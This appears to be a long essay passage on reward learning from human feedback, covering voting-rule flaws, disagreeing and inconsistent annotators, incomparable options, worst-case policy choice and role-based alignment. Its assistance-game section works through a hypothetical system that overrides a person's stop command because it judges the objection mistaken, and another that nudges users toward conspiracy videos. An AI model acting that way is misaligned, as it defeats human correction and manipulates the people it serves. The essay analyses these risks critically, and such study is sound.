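The highest reward goes to A before the copy and to B afterwards, although nobody has changed their mind and A still beats every other reply by 60% to 40%. Voting theorists call an option that wins all its head-to-head contests a *Condorcet winner*, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it as a known weakness that reward learning inherits from Borda.

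People can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 33.3% and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Paraphrases are common in training data because language models write most of the replies and often give the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues show that standard training isn't robust to these near-copies. They propose weighting each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other reply in the data, so replies in a crowded region count for less. In our example, C and its paraphrase would each get about half of C's former weight, and A would win again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust if people's preferences change gradually from one reply to a similar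 one. In their test on replies to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones.

The correction requires a measure of how similar two replies are. "See a doctor" and "see a doctor now" are close in wording, but a person with chest pains may not consider them duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that the designer no longer has to find duplicates but now has to specify when replies count as close.

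Other developers change the rule without discussing it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair of replies before training. In the same idealised setting, the learned rewards then rank replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. This rule picks A in both versions of the example, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority.

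### Detecting a disagreement

A standard reward function gives each reply one number, so it has no way to represent a dispute. The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose gives each reply a whole distribution of values. In one version, reply $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and the chance that it beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

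where $\Phi$ turns the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. Replies whose results are hard to reconcile with one fixed value get a larger spread.

They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers hid which half each comparison came from, then measured the share of the variation in value that the replies themselves explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the first version's score for the combined data and the second version's score for the harmlessness data alone, a designer would need something to compare a score with before concluding that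 the data were mixed.

The spread also helped make the reward model safer. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The second version did so for 13.4% when the researchers scored each reply near the bottom of its distribution, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two points lower. Scoring replies this way comes close to giving a veto to whichever context rates a reply lowest. That seems right for harmful answers, but it would also let a few people with intense dislikes decide what everyone else sees.

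The method can't recover the missing information about how much the outcome matters to each person. In the 70–30 example, $x$ wins slightly more than half the time, so the formula requires $\mu_x$ to be above $\mu_y$ whatever the spreads are. The model would rank $x$ higher on average, as the standard one does, because a normal distribution can't represent a majority with a weak preference and a minority with a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context are in general not enough to identify average utility, so a more flexible distribution wouldn't always work either.

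### Correcting for the way each person uses a scale

If annotators give scores as well as comparisons, a designer can at least see that some of them are generous and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tries to correct for this. He starts with a reward model trained on everybody's comparisons and fits a straight line for each person $j$, which turns the model's reward $r$ into the score that person would give:

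$$\text{score}_j = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ measures how generously a person scores, and the slope $\alpha_j$ measures how widely they spread their scores. Most people have rated only a few replies, so Raj moves each person's line towards the average line, moving it further when that person's data are noisier.

He tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 75 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with each person's own line, and 23.3 with the adjusted individual lines. The adjusted lines therefore reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line for everybody. On a separate dataset of harm ratings, the error fell by 9.66%. The method doesn't always transfer. When Raj repeated it with reward models built on three Llama models and trained to score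 coherence, two of the three results got worse.

Stretching and shifting each person's scores makes the model no better at predicting which of two replies that person prefers. Accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because this adjustment can't change the order of someone's scores as long as the slope is positive. Raj also found that most of the improvement remained when he scrambled the model's rewards, so most of it came from knowing how generously each person rates.

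The difficulty here is interpreting the slope. Suppose one student's scores range from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100. The second student may care five times as much about the replies or may just use more extreme numbers, and we can't tell which from the ratings. A designer who stretches both sets of scores to the same range assumes that the students have equally much at stake, while one who leaves the scores alone assumes that the second has more at stake.

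### When no reward function fits the group

Combined feedback may not produce a ranking at all, even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses such a cycle to study how much detail a reward model should see. To fit a win rate of 2/3, a reward function needs a gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would add up to about 2.08. But the gaps of any reward function add up to zero around a cycle, because the cycle ends at the reply where it started.

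Dong and colleagues divide the error of a reward model into two parts. One part comes from treating different replies as identical because the model's features don't distinguish them. The other comes from conflicting preferences that no single set of rewards can fit. Under mild conditions, richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more preference cycles. In experiments with simulated preferences and three real datasets (ratings of jokes, preferences for sushi and judgements of chatbot replies), the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

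I don't think this result is a reason to give reward models fewer features. In the paper's three-reply example, the best fit gives all the replies the same reward whether the features are coarse or rich, so the total error is the same and only its classification changes. More generally, a reward function doesn't have to use the extra features, so with unlimited data and no limits on the function, richer features can't make the best fit worse. The experimental results presumably reflect limits on data or on fitting. The result is still a useful warning that giving a model more facts about the replies won't make people agree about them.

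Limits on the reward function can cause a fitted model to rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator. Halpern and colleagues describe this result for reward models that add up weighted features of a reply. A single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting many of them better may mean getting a unanimous one wrong.

### Everyday comparisons and rules that need none

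Still, people compare each other's interests every day without a theory of common units. A nurse decides which patient to treat first, and a passenger gives up a seat to someone on crutches. They don't need an exact scale either. In the 70–30 example, $y$ has the higher total if the minority's stake is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the majority's. Hardly anyone would doubt that a student's college education outweighs another student's annoyance at an irrelevant paragraph by more than that.

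I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't solve the problem for pooled reward learning. The nurse can see who is bleeding. Sen argued for the same reason that a planner may need information beyond people's rankings, such as comparable measures of welfare or what people are able to do with their lives. A dataset that records only which response each anonymous annotator chose has none of this information, so the designer has to add it and decide how much it should count.

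Another option is a voting rule that uses only the share of people who prefer each reply to each other one, so it doesn't compare people's stakes. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which assign each reply a probability so that no other mixture of replies would win a head-to-head vote against the lottery, on average. If one reply beats all the others, as A did, it gets a probability of one. In the balanced cycle, each reply gets one third. Exact copies of a reply make no difference, though near-copies still can.

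In the 70–30 example, a maximal lottery always picks $x$, as does any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options. These rules treat people equally in that each has one vote, but they do not protect a minority with much more to lose.

Halpern and colleagues calculate how large the loss can be when everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose what they value more. When $\eta$ is large, the best reply can have at least about $\eta$ times the total value of the reply that standard training picks. With one anonymous comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a ratio better than about $\eta/2$, and maximal lotteries achieve that. The guarantee gets worse as people become more decisive, because decisive choices reveal less about how much is at stake. These are worst cases, and adding up rewards assumes that a reward of 1 means the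 same for everybody.

Asking each person a second question helps with some of this. When people split evenly between two replies, one comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or two halves strongly disagree. If we ask everyone twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong views almost never will. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population. But a student who picks the Pell Grant paragraph both times may need the money or may just like thorough answers, and somebody has to ask her what she would do without it to find out which.

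## Can people be asked for everything that matters?

If the designer asked the student what she would do without the Pell Grant, her answer would show how much the paragraph matters to her. But the designer first has to think of that question, and of every other question whose answer could change what the chatbot should do. People who write contracts have a similar problem, because they have to decide in advance what should happen in situations they may never have thought of.

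### Why contracts and rewards leave cases open

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract with a worker. Ideally, an employer would write a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Economists and legal scholars have known for decades that people can rarely write one. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 fails to capture what the parties intend if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

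Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the case, or because a clause about it didn't seem worth the effort. Others exist because nobody can describe the case unambiguously or prove to a court that it occurred. The equivalent for a designer is a reward that no known method can train a system on. People also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide, just as a designer may release a system and plan to revise its reward. Someone with private information may also avoid raising a case because doing so would reveal it, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such bargaining has a less obvious counterpart in AI.

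Leaving a gap in a contract can be sensible. Suppose the chance of a hurricane is 1 in 1,000, and that the lack of a clause about it would then cost the parties $200. The clause is worth 20 cents, which hardly pays for a minute of discussion. But if a chatbot has a million conversations a day, a case with the same odds comes up about a thousand times daily. Its designer therefore has reason to ask about much rarer cases than the pea farmer does, and there are many such cases.

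Learning the reward from feedback doesn't close these gaps, and it can make them harder to see. Anyone who reads a contract can notice that it doesn't mention hurricanes. But a learned reward function scores every step, and the score looks the same whether people judged similar steps or the function is extrapolating from very different ones.

Asking only about the easy parts can also backfire, because a system may neglect whatever its reward leaves out, as Alice's assistant did when only her work counted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by economists Holmström and Milgrom suggesting that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for high test scores, because teachers rewarded for scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car worse at making room for other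 drivers.

Yet people often sign incomplete contracts, and most of these contracts work. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that her contract also has *implied terms*, which come from law and custom. If she broke the vase, she might lose pay, her job or her reputation, or just feel guilty. They conjecture that an AI system will similarly need to predict what a community would condemn. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right choice could change if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, and change again if the vase were sacred to those patients.

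A system with this ability would need far fewer answers from each person. Language models have learned a lot about human customs since 2018, and a current one would presumably avoid the vase. But implied terms are clearest where the community already agrees, and it has no settled custom about how hard an AI trainer may push a tired woman to exercise. Parties to a contract who can't agree on an implied term can go to court, but that wouldn't be practical for each of a million conversations a day.

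### How many questions would it take?

Suppose the designer has thought of everything relevant and only has to find out how much each thing counts. A hospital wants an AI system to help decide which of two patients should get a kidney, and eight yes-or-no facts about each patient matter, such as whether they have young children. If each fact counts the same regardless of the others, the designer needs eight weights. But the facts may interact. For example, a long wait might count in a patient's favour only if the transplant would add several years to their life. Any of the 28 pairs of facts could interact like this. If any combination of facts can interact, each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible kinds of patient needs a separate number.

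Suppose each weight can take ten values. Eight weights then allow $10^8$ possible reward functions. In the worst case, the answer to a yes-or-no question rules out at most half of those that remain, so the designer may need at least 27 questions, because $2^{27}$ is the first power of two above $10^8$.

| How the facts combine | Numbers to learn | Fewest yes-or-no questions that guarantee an answer |
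|---|---|---|
| They add up | 8 | 27 |
| They add up, and pairs can interact | 36 | 120 |
| Any combination can matter | 256 | 851 |

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a study of decisions like these, participants took about 22 minutes to answer 60 comparisons. At that pace, 27 questions would take ten minutes and 851 would take more than five hours. With twenty facts instead of eight, the last row would have over a million numbers to learn. Designers therefore usually assume that most facts don't interact, which greatly reduces the number of questions but introduces an error wherever they do.

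The minimum in the table also assumes that every question is as informative as possible. If a designer picks comparisons at random, the learner can often predict the answer. When the learner is already 95% sure of the answer, hearing it provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both answers seem equally likely. One evenly balanced question therefore provides as much information as about three and a half of these predictable ones. *Active querying* means choosing each question according to what the learner doesn't yet know, as the robot did when it asked people about features they had neglected to teach. But active querying can't go below the minimum in the table if the answers are only yes or no.

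### Differences that people don't notice

People also make mistakes, and they make more of them when the important difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the person would find if they considered everything relevant, and $\beta$ measures how much attention they give the comparison. $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring replies in a familiar format. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that $\eta$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1.

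Suppose one medical answer is correct and another is equally fluent but contains a dangerous mistake. The difference in value might be large, say 4, but if $\beta$ is only 0.05, people pick the correct answer 55% of the time. They would do the same with full attention if the difference were 0.2. Xing proves that choices alone can't in general separate value, attention and habit, so a learner can't distinguish a dangerous mistake that people overlook from a trivial difference that they see clearly.

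This is a problem for active querying, because a learner that looks for questions with unpredictable answers may keep asking about differences that people can't see. The answers would be close to random and carry almost no information about value. The number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows as $1/(\beta^2\Delta^2)$, so if attention falls to a tenth of what it was, the designer needs about a hundred times as many.

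Uneven attention can even produce the wrong ranking when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three replies, which we can fill in with invented numbers. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0:

| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | How often the better reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
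| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

On average, A wins 52.5% of its comparisons and B wins 54.9%. B wins more often because people easily notice what is wrong with C when they see it next to B. The fitted rewards follow average win rates, so B gets the highest reward. Everyone here has the same values, so disagreement between people doesn't cause this pattern, though it could in other cases.

Xing reports that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, contain more cyclic preferences than chance would explain. This fits the model, but attentive voters with different tastes could also produce these cycles. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, the sensitivity of people's choices to real differences varied sixfold between people. This is more direct evidence of unequal attention, though judging images is very different from judging medical advice.

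### Do people give the same answer twice?

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's values stay fixed while the designer asks about them. Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

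The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Depending on the scenario, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Someone tossing a coin would do so about 34% to 38% of the time over the same number of repetitions, so the participants' answers were far from random, though quite inconsistent on the harder scenarios. Answers were less steady when the features conflicted than when nearly all of them favoured one patient.

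Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and measured how well the models from different sessions agreed. They then compared the 153 people who were less stable on both measures with the 147 who were more stable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

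Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong that often. But for the unstable group, errors also tended to grow with time since training, which suggests that some people had changed how they decide.

When a person changes which facts she considers, we might want an AI system to follow the change if she has thought harder about the problem, and to ignore it if she is tired. Suppose a participant, Nora, at first considers children, waiting time and years of life gained, but by the fifth session considers only years of life. She would make the same choices whether she had decided that the other facts were distractions or was taking a shortcut to get through another 60 comparisons. The designer should use her later answers in the first case, but her earlier answers are better in the second.

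Keswani and colleagues found this kind of simplification in the participants who gave the steadiest answers. Over the sessions, these participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The researchers conclude that either mental fatigue or a preference that became clearer with practice could explain this, and that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

More data could help show whether Nora's answers had shifted or were just fluctuating. If she picked patient A all four times in the first two sessions and patient B all six times in the last three, we could be fairly confident that they had shifted. But a longer record of choices still wouldn't explain why. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same obstacle when they tried to separate what people want from how they decide.

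The questions may also have changed her. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already had. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

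If a person's answer depends on the wording of the question, the designer can't get a neutral answer by wording it more carefully, because every question has to use some wording. In a DR-MDP, asking a question is an action that can change the person's cognitive state. Every participant in the kidney study answered dozens of comparisons, so we can't tell how they would have judged the last ones without that practice. Someone who has considered 200 pairs of patients may understand her own values better than when she started, but the designer chose the pairs, and a different selection might have led her to different conclusions.

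### When neither option is better

Someone may also keep changing her answer because she has no ranking to report. Suppose you have to give a kidney to either a patient with two young children or one who has waited eight years, and you don't think either has the stronger claim. Then you learn that the transplant would give the parent one more month of life than expected. If the two claims had been exactly equal, the extra month should settle the choice. If you still can't say who should get the kidney, the claims weren't equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement test*. Two options are *incomparable*, in the sense used here, if neither is better and they aren't equal.

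A sceptic can reply that one claim is slightly stronger and you don't know which. The test can't rule this out, because you would hesitate in the same way in both cases.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that we can compare some options of this kind after all, because they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her arguments begins with a talentless painter, clearly a worse artist than Mozart, who improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It seems that no small step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart, so we must be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo, even though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Critics have a reason to distrust this argument because it resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap.

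Whether Chang is right makes little difference to reward learning, because a reward function can't represent either parity or a complete failure of comparison. Given any two options, it assigns a larger reward to one or the same reward to both.

The problem is hard to see in most training data because annotators have to pick a winner. Suppose an annotator compares the parent (A), the parent with the extra month (A+) and the patient who has waited eight years (B). She picks A+ over A 95% of the time, but picks B half the time against either A or A+. If she makes all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. The model therefore predicts that she will pick A+ over B about 66% of the time, and B over A equally often. A system trained to maximise this reward would always choose A+ over B, although her choices showed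 no preference between them.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to the learner, because she may choose at random and reverse herself later. They suggest that people might make such choices by giving the competing considerations weights that the learner can't see. If those weights vary from day to day, their choices will too.

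This could explain why participants in the kidney study were less consistent when the features conflicted. But they might also have found the two patients nearly equal, or overlooked some of the eight features. A forced choice gives the learner the same data in all three cases.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

An obvious remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where a person can also say that the first option is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. They assume that the person judges each option by several objectives, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car, and finds two options incomparable when the objectives conflict.

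With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's advantage on each. Their model gives every answer a score:

- First option better: $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$
- Second option better: $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$
- Equal: $\alpha$
- Incomparable: $\gamma\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|/\sqrt{2}+\beta$

The probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent how readily the person says "equal" and "incomparable" in general ($\beta$ no longer measures attention), and $\gamma$ is how sensitive they are to conflict. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the first car is better by 3 on both speed and safety, the person prefers it 88% of the time. If it is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, they answer "incomparable" about 70% of the time. If the cars match on both, "equal" is the most likely answer, at 35%.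 With a forced choice, the last two cases would look the same, because the person would pick each car half the time in both.

The extra answer makes learning harder, however. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases can have a convex loss for every answer, so an algorithm that improves its estimate step by step can get stuck before reaching the best one. For example, "incomparable" should be likely when the first car is much faster and much less safe, and also when it is much slower and much safer, but less likely halfway between, where the cars are equal. An algorithm that starts on the wrong side of that midpoint may never cross it. For two objectives, their method still finds the best estimate, but finding an efficient method for three remains an open problem.

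They also prove how much can be learned from the answers under their model, even with unlimited data. If the comparisons are varied enough, which with eight features takes at least 36 different combinations of feature differences, the learner can recover the sum of the objectives exactly. It can't recover how strongly they conflict, because a larger conflict combined with a lower sensitivity to conflict would produce the same answers. With two objectives, it also can't tell which is which, since swapping $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ leaves all four scores unchanged. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The guarantees about which policies are good are weaker with three objectives and guarantee nothing with four or more.

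With two objectives, weighting the learned objectives still yields only policies that no other policy beats on both. But the method may miss some good policies, and it doesn't choose between a faster car and a safer one. The theory also assumes that people answer "incomparable" because of a real conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also give that answer because the question is ambiguous or they lack information. Some annotators would probably use it to avoid thinking, as they already could with "equal".

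### Asking for reasons

All of these difficulties arise when people can only pick from a short list of answers. Someone who can explain herself may convey much more. If Nora says that past crimes should never count, she removes one of the eight facts and halves the number of possible patients from 256 to 128. If she also says that the other facts add up, only seven weights remain to be learned. A choice between two patients could never rule out so much. She can also mention a fact that the designer left out, which she couldn't do by answering a fixed list of comparisons.

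Asking Nora to explain her choices might also distinguish the two stories about her. She could say that she was tired in the last session, or that she had come to think years of life were all that mattered. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting explanations for this reason. They also suggest showing people their inconsistent answers. If Nora chose A on Monday and B on Thursday, researchers could ask her which choice she stands by, if either.

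Their own study gives some reason for caution. Participants who completed all five sessions rated and ranked how important each feature was, and could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with the features that seemed to drive people's choices. The ratings matched least well for the people with the most stable answers, probably because they relied on only a few features but rated others as important too. The groups differed only slightly in how well their ratings matched, and showed no clear difference in their rankings or written descriptions. The study didn't report whether a model given the explanations would predict people's choices better.

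An explanation can be right even when it doesn't match the person's choices. If Nora says that dependent children matter but ignores them when she chooses, her choices may fall short of a standard she wants to meet. In that case, the designer should trust what she says. But she may also be giving the answer that sounds kinder, so the designer still needs an assumption about when to believe her, as with Alice's answers about what she wants.

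Other signals have the same problem. Xing found that the time people took to answer carried information about the size of the difference between two images, which a single choice doesn't reveal. But in the kidney study, people who took longer tended to be slightly less consistent. A slow answer could mean that Nora finds the patients nearly equal, is examining an important difference carefully, or can't compare them.

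The designer can often find out which by asking follow-up questions. If she has overlooked something, the designer can point it out, and if she was tired, she can answer again tomorrow. But she may fully understand both patients' circumstances and sincerely report that neither has the better claim. More questions won't produce a ranking she doesn't have, and the hospital must still decide who gets its only kidney.

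## What can a designer do when the right objective cannot be recovered?

Designers often have to act before anyone has settled what their system should pursue, like the hospital with its one kidney. They can choose a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function that fits the feedback, or have the system request clarification when the objective is uncertain. They can also stop aiming for a single reward function, or limit how the system may change people. We can test each approach by checking whether it would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, and what information it would need to do so.

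### Choosing for the worst case

Suppose the feedback fits two candidate reward functions, and the system can take one of three actions. An action's *regret* under a candidate is how much less reward it earns than the best action under that candidate.

| Action | Value under candidate 1 | Value under candidate 2 | Regret under candidate 1 | Regret under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
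| Second | −10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and optimise it as if it were correct. Such a method would choose the first or second action here and could lose 20. The third action is never the best, but it loses at most 6.

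Their framework turns this idea into a general rule. Feedback $F$ leaves a set $\mathcal{R}_F$ of reward functions that fit. The designer lists the options $x$ that could be deployed and defines a loss $L(r,x)$ for using option $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. When the designer is choosing a policy, the loss is its regret. The rule is to choose

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_F} L(r,x)$$

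If the true reward function is in the set, the real loss can't exceed the worst-case loss of the chosen option, which is 6 in our example. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for a particular use. The uninformativeness of Alice's orders at even odds is zero for ordering from the same kitchen, but it could be large once the kitchen changes its odds. If the number is too high, the designer has to get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

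A designer who can assign probabilities to the candidates may prefer to maximise expected value. If candidate 1 has probability $q$, the first action has an expected value of $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$, which beats the third action's 4 when $q$ is above 0.7. At 95%, the first action's expected value is 9, yet the worst-case rule still picks the third. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the designer knows only which reward functions fit, not how likely each one is. An implausible candidate then counts as much as a plausible one, so the choice depends heavily on which candidates the designer rules out beforehand.

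The rule also works only if the candidates measure value in the same unit. If we multiply candidate 2's values by ten, the worst regrets become 200, 20 and 60, and the rule selects the second action instead. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, which limits how large a candidate's rewards can be but doesn't show that two candidates use the same unit. The candidates don't need to share a zero point, because adding 20 to all of candidate 2's values leaves every regret unchanged. However, the same addition would make a rule that maximised the lowest possible *value* switch from the third action to the first.

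Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that fit the feedback and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm gets close to this guarantee with a manageable amount of data and computation.

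They illustrate it with one small simulation, in which an agent moves along a three-lane road with different objects in the lanes. A simulated person valued one of two policies 0.39 more than the other. After six pieces of feedback, the possible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback hadn't established which policy the person preferred.

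A designer could try the rule on Bob by treating his two selves as the two candidates, though Lazzati and Metelli don't propose this. If the system influences him on $k$ of ten steps, the regret is $110k$ according to natural Bob and $200(10-k)$ according to conspiracist Bob. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at $k = 7$, where it is 770. The system would show Bob conspiracy theories on seven steps out of ten, and it would nudge Diana equally often. This compromise between the two evaluations is a bad one if only natural Bob's should count.

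### Asking before acting

The system could also try to learn which candidate is right. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows it. The system starts with a probability for each candidate and updates these probabilities as the person acts or answers questions. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

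Suppose the two candidates in our example are equally likely and asking a question reduces the reward by 1. Without asking, the system's best choice is the third action, worth 4. If the answer would show which candidate is right, asking yields 10 − 1 = 9. If the answer would be the same under both candidates, the system learns nothing, takes the third action and ends up with 4 − 1 = 3. Imperfect answers can still be useful. If the person gives the right answer 80% of the time, asking yields 6 − 1 = 5, but below 75% the system does better by taking the third action without asking.

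A system that is unsure what people want also has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence that it was about to do the wrong thing. The main objection to relying on this is that the system stops deferring once it has learned all it can. In our example, even a perfectly informative question is no longer worth asking when the system is 95% sure of one candidate.

The system may then override people as well as stop asking them. Suppose it is 99% sure of candidate 1 and is about to take the first action when the person tells it to stop. It believes that people object 95% of the time when an action is wrong, and 5% of the time by mistake when it is right. After the objection, the probability of candidate 1 is

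$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$$

This is still above 0.7, so the system goes ahead.

If the system's model is correct, going ahead is the better bet. But the model may leave out the true reward function. Suppose the person hates both of the first two actions, which neither candidate allows for. The system may still become nearly certain of whichever candidate predicts the person's behaviour less badly, and it will then interpret protests as mistakes. The worst-case guarantee also fails, because the true reward function isn't in the set. A designer could require the system to stop whenever anyone tells it to, whatever it has inferred. That would be safer in this case, but it wouldn't protect conspiracist Bob, who never tells it to stop.

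Experiments in which robots asked people about neglected features provide some evidence that asking can help, but everyone in those experiments agreed about what the robot should do. Asking Bob and Diana about their ratings can't distinguish their cases, because their answers match. The system could ask whether they had signed up for the service, but it would already need some view about why that matters.

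### Judging a system by its role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the general target of alignment. They think reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For other tasks, they think an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

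A designer training Diana's system could then ask her whether a good trainer would nudge her, instead of whether she wants a nudge. Tired Diana might hate the nudge and still say that a good trainer would give it, so her two selves could agree on the standard. Bob's selves might also agree that a video service shouldn't mislead its users, but they would disagree about which videos are misleading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current training methods treat people's judgements about a particular norm as their overall preferences.

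A role-based approach can treat Bob and Diana differently because it uses information about what each system is for. A trainer's job includes getting reluctant people to exercise, but a video service's job doesn't include turning viewers into conspiracy theorists. Erik's app is a harder case because it is also a kind of coach and he signed up for it. We would need a further norm that coaches mustn't endanger their clients' health. Most people would readily accept that norm, but they might disagree about how hard a trainer may push Diana after she has said no.

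Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, objects that the norms of a role can themselves leave neither of two options better than the other. Wang also expects preferences to remain important, partly because preference data are abundant and partly because the alternatives tend to rely on experts and so are less democratic. Negotiation among everyone affected would answer the concern about democracy if it could be made to work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and they don't claim to have settled how to conduct such a negotiation.

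Agreeing on a role may also achieve little if the company running the system earns more by ignoring it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for a recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. The paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using *thick models of value* that would represent what people care about in a structured way, including their reasons and how one value supports another. A preference ordering can record that Diana chose the couch, but not whether she was exhausted or had decided that rest mattered more. Edelman and colleagues think written principles are also inadequate, because plain text has too little structure for reliable reasoning about new cases.

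They want such models to distinguish a change in values that the person would endorse on reflection from one caused by outside pressure or manipulation. This is roughly the distinction we want between Diana and Bob, but to draw it, a model must include an account of what counts as learning and what counts as manipulation.

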